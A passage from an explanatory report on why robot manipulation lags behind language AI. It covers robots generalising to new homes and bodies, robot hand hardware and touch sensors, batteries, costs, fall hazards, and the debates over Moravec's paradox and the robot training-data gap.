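Those two rates measure different things, because a Figure trial succeeded only if the robot handled all four towels. If the robot's chance was the same for each towel and independent of the others, 62% for all four corresponds to about 89% for each. The resulting failure rate of about 11% per towel is still more than ten times Sunday's, although Figure's robot also had to get the towels into a basket, within a time limit, in homes it didn't know. Zhao's criticism of the reliability is still fair, because people wouldn't keep a household appliance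 that failed four times out of ten.

Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoids, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove imitation learning can't generalise. By his standard, a robot generalises only if it works every time in a new place.

The definition combines two properties worth measuring separately. A robot may fail in a new home because the home is new, or because it does the chore poorly everywhere. Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 model that had trained on the same task in the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much data for the task. If that comparison is sound, Helix 2.5 would have failed about as often in a familiar place, so many of its failures in the 30 homes had little to do with unfamiliarity. This supports Zhao's objection more than Ensslen's.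 A direct test would run the same Helix 2.5 model in both familiar and unfamiliar homes.

Ensslen may still be right about new chores. Figure didn't test the robot on anything it hadn't trained for, such as hanging the towels on a rail instead of folding them.

### New robot bodies and car parts

Skills can also transfer between robots. Two arms with different joints need different commands to make the same movement, so a model trained on one robot normally needs new demonstrations on another. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements between robots without a specialised version for each. The developers demonstrated some tasks only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, and then tested them on other robots. If this works widely, companies can pool their demonstrations instead of collecting new ones for every robot.

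The next version still needed some adjustment for a new body. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* puts this at a few hours for any robot with two arms. That model, from July 2026, could also control a whole humanoid. In one demonstration, the humanoid Apollo 2 responded to a single spoken instruction by fetching a watering can from a table and stooping to put it away on a low shelf, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The model also tied knots and sealed a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand. These demonstrations show that the model can do the tasks, but not how often it succeeds.

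Google DeepMind gave some success rates when it released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls the model the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The developers tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three examples.

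| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

These are large gains in a short time, and the model is also 20% to 30% faster than the earlier one. Google DeepMind promises "human-level dexterity" with a 22-jointed hand on its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, but an adult would not fail to fill a dustpan half the time. The three tasks may also not be typical. Google reports improvements of 30% to 100% depending on the type of task, and 智东西 calls these relative gains. But going from 29% to 75% is a relative gain of nearly 160%, so the range must refer either to averages over groups of tasks or to percentage points.

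The model did best on a narrower job, sorting car parts, for which Google reports a success rate of 96%. In a pilot with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid did this on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. The Gemini Robotics ER model kept track of the job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

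Google hasn't disclosed how many trials it ran, how long the work lasted or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the true rate is probably between 95% and 97%. It also matters whether a trial was one bracket or a full container, since one wrong bracket in a container may hold up the line.

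凤凰网科技 describes the sorting as autonomous, but a worker who frees a jammed bracket or restarts the robot can make a pilot run more smoothly than the robot could alone. Figure counted any trial with a safety intervention as a failure. The 96% can't be compared directly with Helix 2.5's 56% without the same rule, or at least a count of interventions. Even if the robot had no help, it would fail on 40 of every 1,000 attempts, compared with fewer than 10 for the warehouse robots already in production.

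## What do robot bodies still lack?

No robot hand yet combines the movement, touch, strength and durability of a human hand. The best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, and a full-sized humanoid can injure someone if it falls. Better control software won't remove these limits.

### The human hand and its copies

A degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move. An elbow has one, because it only bends and straightens, while a knuckle has two, because the finger can also swing sideways. *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* (Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues, 2025) puts the human hand at about 24, with four in each finger and the rest in the palm. Some robot hands have as many as 27, according to Newman. But some makers count every joint and others count only the joints that a motor can move separately, so the same widely used hand can be counted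 as having 12 degrees of freedom or 6.

The table compares the human hand with some of the best figures for robots. Most of the robot figures come from manufacturers, as collected in November 2026 in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026).

| Property | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | About 24 | Up to 27; 20 to 22 in most leading models |
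| Touch | About 17,000 receptors for light touch | 1,500 sensing points in one commercial hand; 8.3 million in one experimental fingertip |
| Grip strength | Up to 662 newtons in strong young men | 70 newtons in one leading model |
| Length | About 19 cm | The same in several models |
| Durability | Decades, because it heals | 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, by makers' ratings |

Robots match or beat people on several measures, but the best figures come from different devices. Digit 360, which has 8.3 million sensing points, is only a fingertip, and the hand with the 70-newton grip has 21 degrees of freedom, compared with 27 in a human hand.

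Robot hands can now match the human hand's range of movement at low cost. *DexLink Hand* (2026) describes a hand with less than $400 in parts whose thumb joints turn through 365 degrees in total, compared with 302 for a human thumb. Several low-cost hands can also form all 33 grips in a standard list of human grasps, so that test no longer separates good hands from poor ones. One of these hands has a peak fingertip force that averages only 2.14 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a pinch at that force can hold about 220 grams, which is less than the weight of a full mug of coffee.

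Improving one property of a robot's body often makes another worse, largely because of where the motors go. Human muscle delivers about 500 watts per kilogram and a typical electric motor about 100, according to Fabisch and colleagues. A hand with 20 motors inside has room only for ones 6 to 8 millimetres across, which overheat easily and produce modest force. Engineers can instead put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as human tendons do, but the cables rub, stretch and go slack, so the controller can't reliably determine how far a finger has moved. Rigid links are stronger and last longer, but they usually make several joints move together, which limits what the fingers can do with an object.

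A robot may not need a perfect copy of the human hand. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom held objects stably 15% to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15, and that going beyond 23 added little. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21 joints, so this isn't independent evidence. Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers and found that simpler hands were good enough for turning a held object, though more complex hands could do a wider range of tasks. The human design isn't necessarily the best one, since people born with six working fingers on each hand can tie a shoelace with one hand.

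### How touch sensors work, and why they wear out

The human hand has 17,000 touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip, according to Brooks in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The four main kinds together respond to steady pressure, stretching of the skin and vibration, including the faint vibration when an object starts to slip.

Most mass-produced robot hands use a cheap skin whose electrical resistance changes when something squeezes it. The most detailed sensors contain a camera. It looks at the inside of a soft, clear gel with a thin reflective coating on the outside, while red, green and blue lamps light the gel from different directions. When an object dents the gel, each part of the dent tilts towards some lamps and away from others, so its colour changes. For a matt coating, the brightness in each colour is roughly

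$$I_c = \rho\,(\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{l}_c),$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light the coating reflects, $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction the surface faces, and $\mathbf{l}_c$ is the direction and strength of the lamp. Three colours give three equations, which is enough to work out which way each point faces. Software then adds up the slopes to find the shape of the dent, and uses its depth and the gel's stiffness to estimate the force.

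Sensors like this wear out because the sensitive part has to be close to the object. A thick cover spreads the pressure and blurs fine detail, so a dense sensor needs a thin cover. The gel must also be soft enough to dent under a light touch, and soft materials tear easily. Some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for heavy use, according to Newman.

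Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson (2026), in *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how quickly the damage happens. They pressed two commercial sensors against a turning drum of fine sandpaper with about 2 newtons of force. The coatings tore after 24 and 30 seconds. Their own fingertip, which has a polyurethane film 0.085 millimetres thick over the gel, lasted three hours. At twice the force, it lasted 18 minutes.

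They also pushed a blunt probe into each sensor 45 times a minute with 39 newtons of force, about the weight of a 4-kilogram bag. The commercial sensors tore after 25 and 35 minutes, or roughly 1,100 and 1,600 presses. All nine of the new fingertips still worked when the test ended, after at least five days and 324,000 presses. Cottrell and colleagues used only one commercial sensor of each type in each test, and few robots rub against sandpaper all day. The results show that the new design is tougher but don't predict how long it would last at work.

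Wear can also cause errors before anyone notices damage. As the coating peels or the gel slowly changes shape, the same force produces a different image, and the robot misjudges how hard it is pressing, according to *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026). Cottrell and colleagues therefore built the gel into a snap-off cartridge that a worker can replace without recalibrating the sensor.

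Robots may be able to manage with fewer sensors. Pei cites a project that cut the sensors on one hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. The number needed probably depends on the task. Gripping a box firmly requires only rough information about contact, while fitting a part with less than a millimetre to spare requires much more detail.

### The F-TAC Hand

The F-TAC Hand has far denser touch sensing than human skin. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the hand, which is the size of an adult's and contains 17 camera-based sensors. The sensors cover 70% of the palm side and resolve details of 0.1 millimetres, or 10,000 points per square centimetre. Less than 2 square centimetres of the hand therefore has as many sensing points as a whole human hand has touch receptors. To save space,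 the sensors' covers also serve as the structure of the fingers and palm.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether touch helped the hand carry two objects at once. They mounted the hand on a robot arm and tried 60 combinations of objects ten times each. After the hand gripped the first object, software used the touch images to locate the object exactly and check whether it would get in the way of the planned second grasp. If so, the hand switched to a different grasp within about a tenth of a second. The hand succeeded in all 600 trials. Without touch, it would have succeeded in 53.5% of them.

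The 53.5% is a low baseline because it assumes that a hand without touch always carries on with its original plan. In the other 46.5% of trials, the first object was in the way, and all of these counted as failures. A camera watching the hand might have caught some of these cases. The software also knew the shape of every object in advance. The experiment is good evidence that a robot should check its grip and change its plan, but it doesn't show that the robot needs 10,000 sensing points per square centimetre to do so.

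The hand is also much weaker and less flexible than a person's. Its total grasping force is 10.3 newtons, about a sixtieth of a strong man's grip. It has 15 degrees of freedom, but a single cable bends all three joints of each finger, so the joints can't move separately. Its surface is silicone under a film of aluminium powder, and similar soft coatings tore quickly in the sandpaper test.

### Motors that measure force

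Motors for legs have improved more than hands have. An ordinary electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque, so engineers add gears. A gear ratio of $N$ multiplies the torque by $N$, but it also makes the spinning part of the motor $N^2$ times harder to speed up or slow down from outside. At a ratio of 100, it is 10,000 times harder. A leg with gears like that barely gives way when it hits the ground, so the gears take the shock.

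Many early running robots used hydraulics instead, which push the joints with pressurised oil. Hydraulics are very powerful for their weight but noisy, expensive and prone to leaks, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). Quanta Magazine reports that robot makers began replacing them around 2016 with a type of electric motor that Sangbae Kim had pioneered at MIT for the Cheetah robots. These motors are wide and flat, which gives them more torque, so they need little gearing. A gear ratio of 8 multiplies the resistance felt from outside by only 64.

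Low gearing also means low friction, so the current in the motor gives a good estimate of the torque at the joint:

$$\tau = N k_t I,$$

where $I$ is the current and $k_t$ is the torque the motor produces per ampere. Suppose $k_t$ is 0.1 newton-metres per ampere and the ratio is 8. If a knee motor suddenly needs 5 more amperes to hold its position, something is pushing on the joint with 4 newton-metres. At the end of a 40-centimetre shin, that is a push of 10 newtons. The robot can detect it without a separate force sensor, which saves money and leaves fewer parts to break.

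Researchers had tried reinforcement learning on robots before, but Kim told Quanta Magazine that with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" when it makes a mistake. A robot with the new motors could survive the errors of a controller trained in simulation. Kim gives the learning method much of the credit for better walking but calls the hardware "the enabler". Many four-legged robots and humanoids, including Unitree's, have since adopted the design.

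Robot fingers have no room for wide, flat motors. Some hands have low-friction motors at each joint, but these provide less force than cables from the forearm can. Several experts Quanta Magazine interviewed wanted strong, light, yielding hands that can also measure force through their motors.

Russ Tedrake, another MIT roboticist, disagrees that the body is the obstacle and told the magazine that people who blame the hardware are "making excuses". Like Harimus, he points to how much a person can do with a robot by remote control. This is a good argument about movement and strength, but a short remote-control session doesn't test whether the fingers will last through a month of work.

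### Batteries, prices and repairs

In February 2026 the best four-legged robots could work for about two hours on a charge, according to Rivière and Denain. Wheeled robots lasted 10 to 20 hours, though they struggled on slopes and rough ground. Legged robots use more energy partly because their motors have to hold them up even when they stand still.

A bigger battery lets a robot work longer, but the robot uses some of the extra energy to carry the added weight. A robot that draws 500 watts uses 1 kilowatt-hour in two hours, which requires 4 kilograms of battery at 250 watt-hours per kilogram. An eight-hour shift would require at least 16 kilograms. Companies can swap batteries or charge some robots while others work, but then they need more batteries or more robots.

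Prices vary about tenfold among humanoids alone. Rivière and Denain listed these in February 2026, and some have probably changed since.

| Robot | Price, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | $13,500 |
| 1X NEO, a household humanoid | $20,000, or $500 a month |
| Galaxea AI R1 Lite | $40,000 |
| Figure's humanoid | $130,000 |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch, a box unloader | $300,000 to $500,000 (estimate) |

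Hands can account for a large share of a robot's cost. In November 2026, Pei listed Unitree's hand with 22 degrees of freedom at about $6,500, so a pair would cost nearly as much as the G1 did in February. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, long a standard research model, costs more than $100,000. A simple hand with six degrees of freedom costs about $930.

The purchase price doesn't include repairs, and hands may need a lot of them. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so a hand rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps would reach its limit in one to two months. If a business had to replace two $6,500 hands every 60 days, the hands alone would cost about $217 a day. Pei warns that the ratings can't be used to predict actual replacement dates, because makers don't all test with the same loads or define failure in the same way. A hand might last much longer with light parcels and fail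 far sooner with heavy ones. Companies that install robots report that some popular hands break after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram object.

In Figure's trial at BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part. Some designers now try to limit the damage when parts are overloaded. The joints of the ORCA hand pop out of place before they break, and the hand completed 10,000 cycles in a row without failing, though that is only about one day's work in a warehouse. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Companies have since put more hands of this kind on production lines, but Pei still considers durability the main limit.

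### The danger of falls

A falling humanoid can hurt people by landing on them or by hitting them with its legs as it tries to recover. Brooks explains that humanoids balance by using powerful motors to make fast corrections. If a correction fails and the feet leave the ground, the legs still have the energy from the motors and may swing into whatever is nearby.

Brooks argues that small humanoids, which seem safe to stand beside, tell us little about the safety of large ones. If a robot is made $s$ times as large in every direction, its volume, and therefore its mass, is multiplied by $s^3$. Brooks concludes that it needs $s^3$ times as much energy to move in the same way. A robot 50% taller would need about 3.4 times as much energy, and one twice as tall would need 8 times as much. Thicker legs to support the extra weight would raise the energy further.

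The energy of a simple fall grows even faster, because the larger robot also falls further. This energy is

$$E = mgh,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass, so doubling every dimension multiplies it by 16. A 7.5-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 45 centimetres up releases about 33 joules if it falls flat. A robot of 60 kilograms with its centre of mass at 90 centimetres releases about 530, as much as a 54-kilogram sack dropped from a height of 1 metre. Real robots don't keep exactly the same proportions as they get larger, so the ratio will vary, but the danger clearly grows much faster than the height.

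Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid. Keeping that distance would rule out most housework with people at home, as well as helping an elderly person out of bed. Companies don't always keep it. In a video of Figure's September 2026 test in homes, a person handed the robot a basket. But we can't tell from one safe handover how often a robot falls or how badly it would injure someone.

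A standing humanoid may collapse onto the person who switches it off, whereas a factory arm can lock its joints when it loses power. Factories can keep people out of the robot's area, as they already do with other industrial machines. A commenter on Brooks's post, who seems to work for Agility Robotics, defended this approach and gave two years as a conservative estimate for when a humanoid could safely leave its enclosure in a factory. Brooks was sceptical, and recalled standing much too close to one of Agility's robots when it fell.

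### Slow parts and fast chips

Computing improves much faster than batteries. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The first commercial lithium-ion cells, in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and good ones now store around 300, a gain of a little under 4% a year. At those rates, after five years the computing power sold each quarter would be almost 100 times greater, while a two-hour battery life would increase to about 2 hours 25 minutes.

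This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the chip figure includes growth in the number of chips sold, while the battery figure is for a single kilogram of battery. Sales of robot hands are also growing quickly. Market trackers estimate that companies sold 19,200 in China in 2025 and forecast 70,200 for 2026, though nobody has audited these numbers. Factories can therefore make more mechanical parts, and make them more cheaply, within a year or two, but making each part stronger, lighter or more durable takes much longer.

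Testing is one reason. Figure's simulated robots can get almost 23 years of walking practice in an hour, but a durability test on a real hand can't run much faster than the hand can move. Pei expects industrial hands to need to last at least a million grasps. At one grasp every three seconds, a million grasps take about 35 days. If a cable snaps on day 30, engineers have to change the design, build another hand and start again.

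## Why has handling objects lagged behind language?

Weak hands and small batteries explain only part of the lag, because a person steering a robot by remote control can often do tasks with it that its software can't. Researchers have attributed the rest to evolution, a shortage of training data, the missing sense of touch, and the difficulty of practising in the physical world. More than one of these explanations can be right, but they lead to different predictions, and the results of 2025 and 2026 fit some better than others.

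### Evolution and the dispute over Moravec's paradox

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. He wrote in *Mind Children* that the parts of the brain for sensing and moving hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has therefore had far longer to refine grasping than algebra. On this view, people find algebra hard only because their brains are poorly adapted to it, not because it is especially difficult.

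People also can't explain their oldest skills. An engineer can write down all the rules of chess, but not how to keep hold of a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence compares programming a robot to telling someone how to play the violin, since even an expert's instructions are only a starting point.

The skills that evolved earliest have not been the hardest to build, so evolution is not the main reason handling objects has lagged. Animals could see and walk hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands. Yet programs could name the main object in a photograph about as well as people by 2015, and robots now outrun sprinters. Handling objects evolved most recently of these skills and has advanced least.

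Language also fits Moravec's paradox poorly. Pinker's 1994 examples of things that are easy for a child but extremely hard for engineers included answering a question and lifting a pencil. Programs that played good checkers couldn't hold an ordinary conversation, which depends on common sense. Language models now can, even though talking is still effortless for people. A defender of Moravec could reply that language is much younger than grasping, but then how easily people do something is a poor guide to how hard it will be for machines.

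In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan objects that researchers have never tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Suppose that, of 400 tasks, 100 are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. Difficulty for people would not predict difficulty for machines. But researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, and make little progress on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If they looked only at the other 200, they would find that every task that was easy for people was hard for machines, and every task that was hard for people was easy for machines.

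This is a good reason not to use the paradox to predict which ability machines will gain next. The lag in handling objects is still real, since it is a fact about particular tasks and doesn't depend on a general rule. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a podcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the paradox is "undeniable" but that its explanation is a separate question.

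*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* offers another explanation, which is that task difficulty spans many powers of ten, while the range between what people find easy and very hard is narrow. On a scale from 0 to 10, people might find object recognition easy at level 8 and difficult at level 9, but manipulating symbols easy at 0.5 and very difficult at 1.5. A machine at level 5 on both scales would beat everyone at symbols and lose to everyone at recognition. The numbers are guesses, but the idea would explain why machines sometimes go from hopeless to superhuman within a few years. If it also holds for handling objects, slow progress so far is only weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

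### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg argues that handling objects involves far more possibilities than language, so a robot needs vastly more examples to cover them. A sentence is a sequence of words, each drawn from about 20,000 in common use. A hand has some 20 joints that can all move at once, so with only ten positions for each joint there would be $10^{20}$ possible poses at every instant.

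Size alone can't explain the lag. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, yet programs learned to sort such pictures from about 1.2 million examples. Humanoid robots can run, which requires coordinating dozens of joints. Most combinations of pixels or joint angles never come up, so a system needs enough examples only of the ones that matter, but for robots these are scarce.

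Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would take about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of experience, 100,000 times less.

Anyone can check the text part of this estimate. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026), a blog post, puts the training data of a leading language model at roughly $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ tokens. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. A year has 525,960 minutes, so reading without a break would take

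$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{13}}{1.3 \times 300 \times 525{,}960} \approx 73{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

At some reading speeds, a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robot data can't grow as fast as that text did, because people had already written the text for other reasons. Eight hours of controlling a robot remotely produces only eight hours of data, Goldberg told UC Berkeley News in an interview that also ran as The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

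Companies have since collected much more data. The table compares three figures with 100,000 years, or 877 million hours: the size of the largest open robot dataset, reported by the newsletter Understanding AI; the size of a commercial dataset from the data company Scale AI, reported in IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*; and an investment firm's estimate of the world total, cited by Li, a blogger.

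| Collection | Hours | How many times larger 100,000 years is |
|---|---|---|
| Largest open robot dataset, ABC-130K | 3,500 | 250,000 |
| Largest reported robot dataset, August 2025 | About 8,800 | 100,000 |
| Scale AI's collection | Over 100,000 | Under 8,800 |
| All usable data on robots handling objects (estimate) | 300,000 | 2,900 |
| Figure's recordings of human behaviour, one year at the rate of September 2026 | 18 million | 48 |

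The last row covers recordings of people, which aren't robot data because they don't include commands for a robot's motors. But if such recordings are a good substitute, the gap is already closing quickly.

Nobody knows whether a robot needs 100,000 years of experience. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces after living for about 53,000 hours, many of them asleep, which is fewer hours than Scale AI has collected. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar comparison in bytes, estimating that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data by eye as the largest language models trained on. An hour of a child's life may contain more useful information than an hour of reading or of steering a robot. Children may also learn more efficiently, or start with evolved abilities.

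*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reaches a far more hopeful figure than Goldberg's. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount used for Llama 2, an older language model. It assumes that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame is worth one token, since successive frames are nearly alike. One robot working without a break would need over 6,000 years. Allowing generously for downtime and useless recordings raises this to 70,000. The post then assumes 1,000 robots, ten years of simulated data for each year of real data, and another tenfold gain from video of people:

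$$\frac{70{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10 \times 10} = 0.7 \text{ years}.$$

Aiming for 15 trillion tokens instead would raise this to about five years, which is still not long. The weak point is the multiplication, which works only if simulation and video each supply something different that robots need. The post concedes that this may be false if the hard part is the contact between the gripper and the object, because simulators model contact badly and cameras hardly record it.

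### Can video, simulation or working robots fill the gap?

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking things. But a robot needs the exact path of each finger in three dimensions, and video is two-dimensional. Goldberg didn't expect researchers to find a way to recover those paths from video in the foreseeable future.

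A year later this looks too pessimistic. Pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised Helix 2.5's success in unfamiliar homes from about 9% to 56%. Understanding AI (2026) reports that in August 2026 the start-up Skild AI said its model S1 could do a new task lasting up to ten minutes after seeing one video of it. Companies are also making recordings that are easier to learn from than YouTube videos. Some pay people to do chores in gloves or exoskeletons that capture their hand movements. The start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free if its cleaners could wear cameras in their caps.

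Simulation gives robots as much practice as developers can pay for, and it works well for walking. As one robotics executive told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Handling objects is harder to simulate because a hand changes whatever it touches, friction depends on tiny irregularities in two surfaces, and soft things bend. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

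The Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome these errors by generating 5,704 hours of simulated movements in 94,200 different scenes. A real robot trained on this data could put an apple on a plate. The researchers left out cloth, rope, food and tight-fitting parts because simulators don't yet represent them well enough. Simulation can therefore supply data for moving rigid objects, but not yet for most laundry or cooking.

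Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do paid work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, combines learning with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning. Its machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and recorded a combined 22 years of experience. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. The data improve the machines, which can then take on related jobs such as stacking.

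Twenty-two years of data is a tiny part of 100,000, and all of it comes from handling packages. Sorting a million parcels teaches a robot little about handling cutlery. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a robot needs a lot of varied data to become useful, but nobody will put it to work until it is useful.

Roboticists publicly debated in May 2025 whether "data will solve robotics and automation". MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports the view that the field will probably need both data and models. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* concludes that data will solve the problem, "Eventually". Its author used to favour hand-designed planning but changed position partly because equipment became cheaper. A mobile kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about as much as one arm used to.

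One important test supports the data explanation. If robots lag because they lack experience, then broad experience should help them even with tasks it didn't include. Physical Intelligence found this in the Robot Olympics, where an ordinary vision-language model without robot pretraining never succeeded, despite having the same demonstrations as a model with it. The company therefore treats Moravec's paradox as a problem of "data sparsity". People don't post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because everyone knows how to do it but can't put it into words. However, these results don't show whether more data of the same kind will take robots from succeeding half the time to succeeding nearly always.

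### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks argued in September 2025 that companies were collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had announced that they would train humanoids on video of people at work. Such video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or whether an object is starting to slip.

Brooks says learning worked for speech, images and text because engineers first put the data into a suitable form. Speech programs cut sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and separate the frequencies, using methods that telephone engineers developed to suit human hearing. Image networks had a built-in structure, modelled on the brains of cats and monkeys, that let them recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. Language models receive text already divided into tokens. People have long known how to record and replay sounds, pictures and words, but nobody has an equivalent technology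 for touch.

Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. She could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles, so a robot with only cameras has even less sensory information than she did.

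Yet she did light the match. She had also learned the task with touch and then suddenly lost that sense, whereas a robot trained without touch can learn to rely on other signals from the start. A reader of Brooks's post raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from other people's and wouldn't be enough for factory work or nursing. People with normal touch can, for example, reach into a bag without looking and pull out the right object.

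Sceptics once made a similar argument about language. They said a program could never use words well without seeing or feeling the things the words refer to, and language models proved them wrong. The comparison with images has also weakened. Many newer vision models cut a picture into patches and learn much of what engineers used to build in, although they need more data to do so.

The best evidence against Brooks comes from robots that do delicate work by sight. Brooks had endorsed a list of robots' limitations by Holson, who proposed the Robot Olympics. Holson guessed that robots trained on demonstrations were precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is far too coarse to put a key in a lock. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robot put a key in a lock. It also spread peanut butter and peeled an orange, though it peeled the orange with a tool that the rules didn't allow.

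These successes are narrow. The robot learned to turn a sock inside out from 176 successful examples, which took about eight hours to collect. It failed about half the time overall, and the lock it opened was in plain view and probably one it had trained on. If Brooks is right, robots should have more trouble when the hand hides the point of contact, as in unlocking a door in the dark or feeling for a coin in a pocket. Nobody has shown a robot doing such things with a camera alone.

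Some failures have nothing to do with touch, and better fingertips wouldn't prevent them. One task in the benchmark *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) requires a robot to pick up an object by the correct part, as a person would pick up a pan by its handle. When the researchers accepted a grasp on any part, the success rate roughly doubled, so about half of the grasps that then counted as successes were on the wrong part.

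*RoboQuest* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. It tested general AI models operating a robot, one skill at a time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80% of these tests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 81%. Both were good at picking up objects and putting them down, but much worse with furniture or tight clearances. A sense of touch would probably help with tight fits, but so would more accurate vision.

Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence disagree with Brooks. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they say that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back. A direct test would be to train two robots, identical except that only one has touch sensors, on the same tasks, including some in which the fingers are out of sight. If the robot without touch caught up as its training data grew, Brooks would be wrong about the need for touch.

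### Why robots can't practise as language models do

A language model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in an hour, and a program marks each attempt. A robot has to wait for real objects to move. Suppose a robot needs a million attempts at a task, and each takes two minutes, including resetting the objects. One robot would need 3.8 years, and a million grasps is two or three times the manufacturer's rated life of a typical robot hand. A hundred robots would finish in two weeks, but somebody would have to buy and repair them.

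Overheating and breakage also interrupt practice. When researchers from Stanford and Simon Fraser University steered a humanoid with a person's movements, its motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes. If a robot drops an egg, someone has to replace it before the next attempt. *The Three Eras of Robot Learning* (2026) adds that cameras drift, grippers wear out and people don't always put objects back in the same place. A method can then appear to get worse when only the setup has changed. Some teams paused publishing eye-catching results to fix such problems. Copying demonstrations then worked much better than researchers had expected, so the method had looked weak partly because the data were poor.

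Scoring a robot's attempts is also difficult. In 2017 researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail by rewarding it only when it finished the job. It started with random movements that never earned a reward, so it never learned. When they also rewarded smaller steps towards the goal, the robot learned in 50 hours, but its grip was awkward and probably wouldn't have worked on a real hammer. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and used a better technique. Pretraining on text gives language models a similar head start.

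If this explanation is right, progress should be rapid where a simulator can supply realistic practice and an automatic score. It fits walking and running very well, and it explains why mathematics has moved faster than legal work. It accounts less well for towel folding, which robots now do reliably after copying people. Physical practice may matter most in the last step, when a robot goes from usually succeeding to almost always succeeding.

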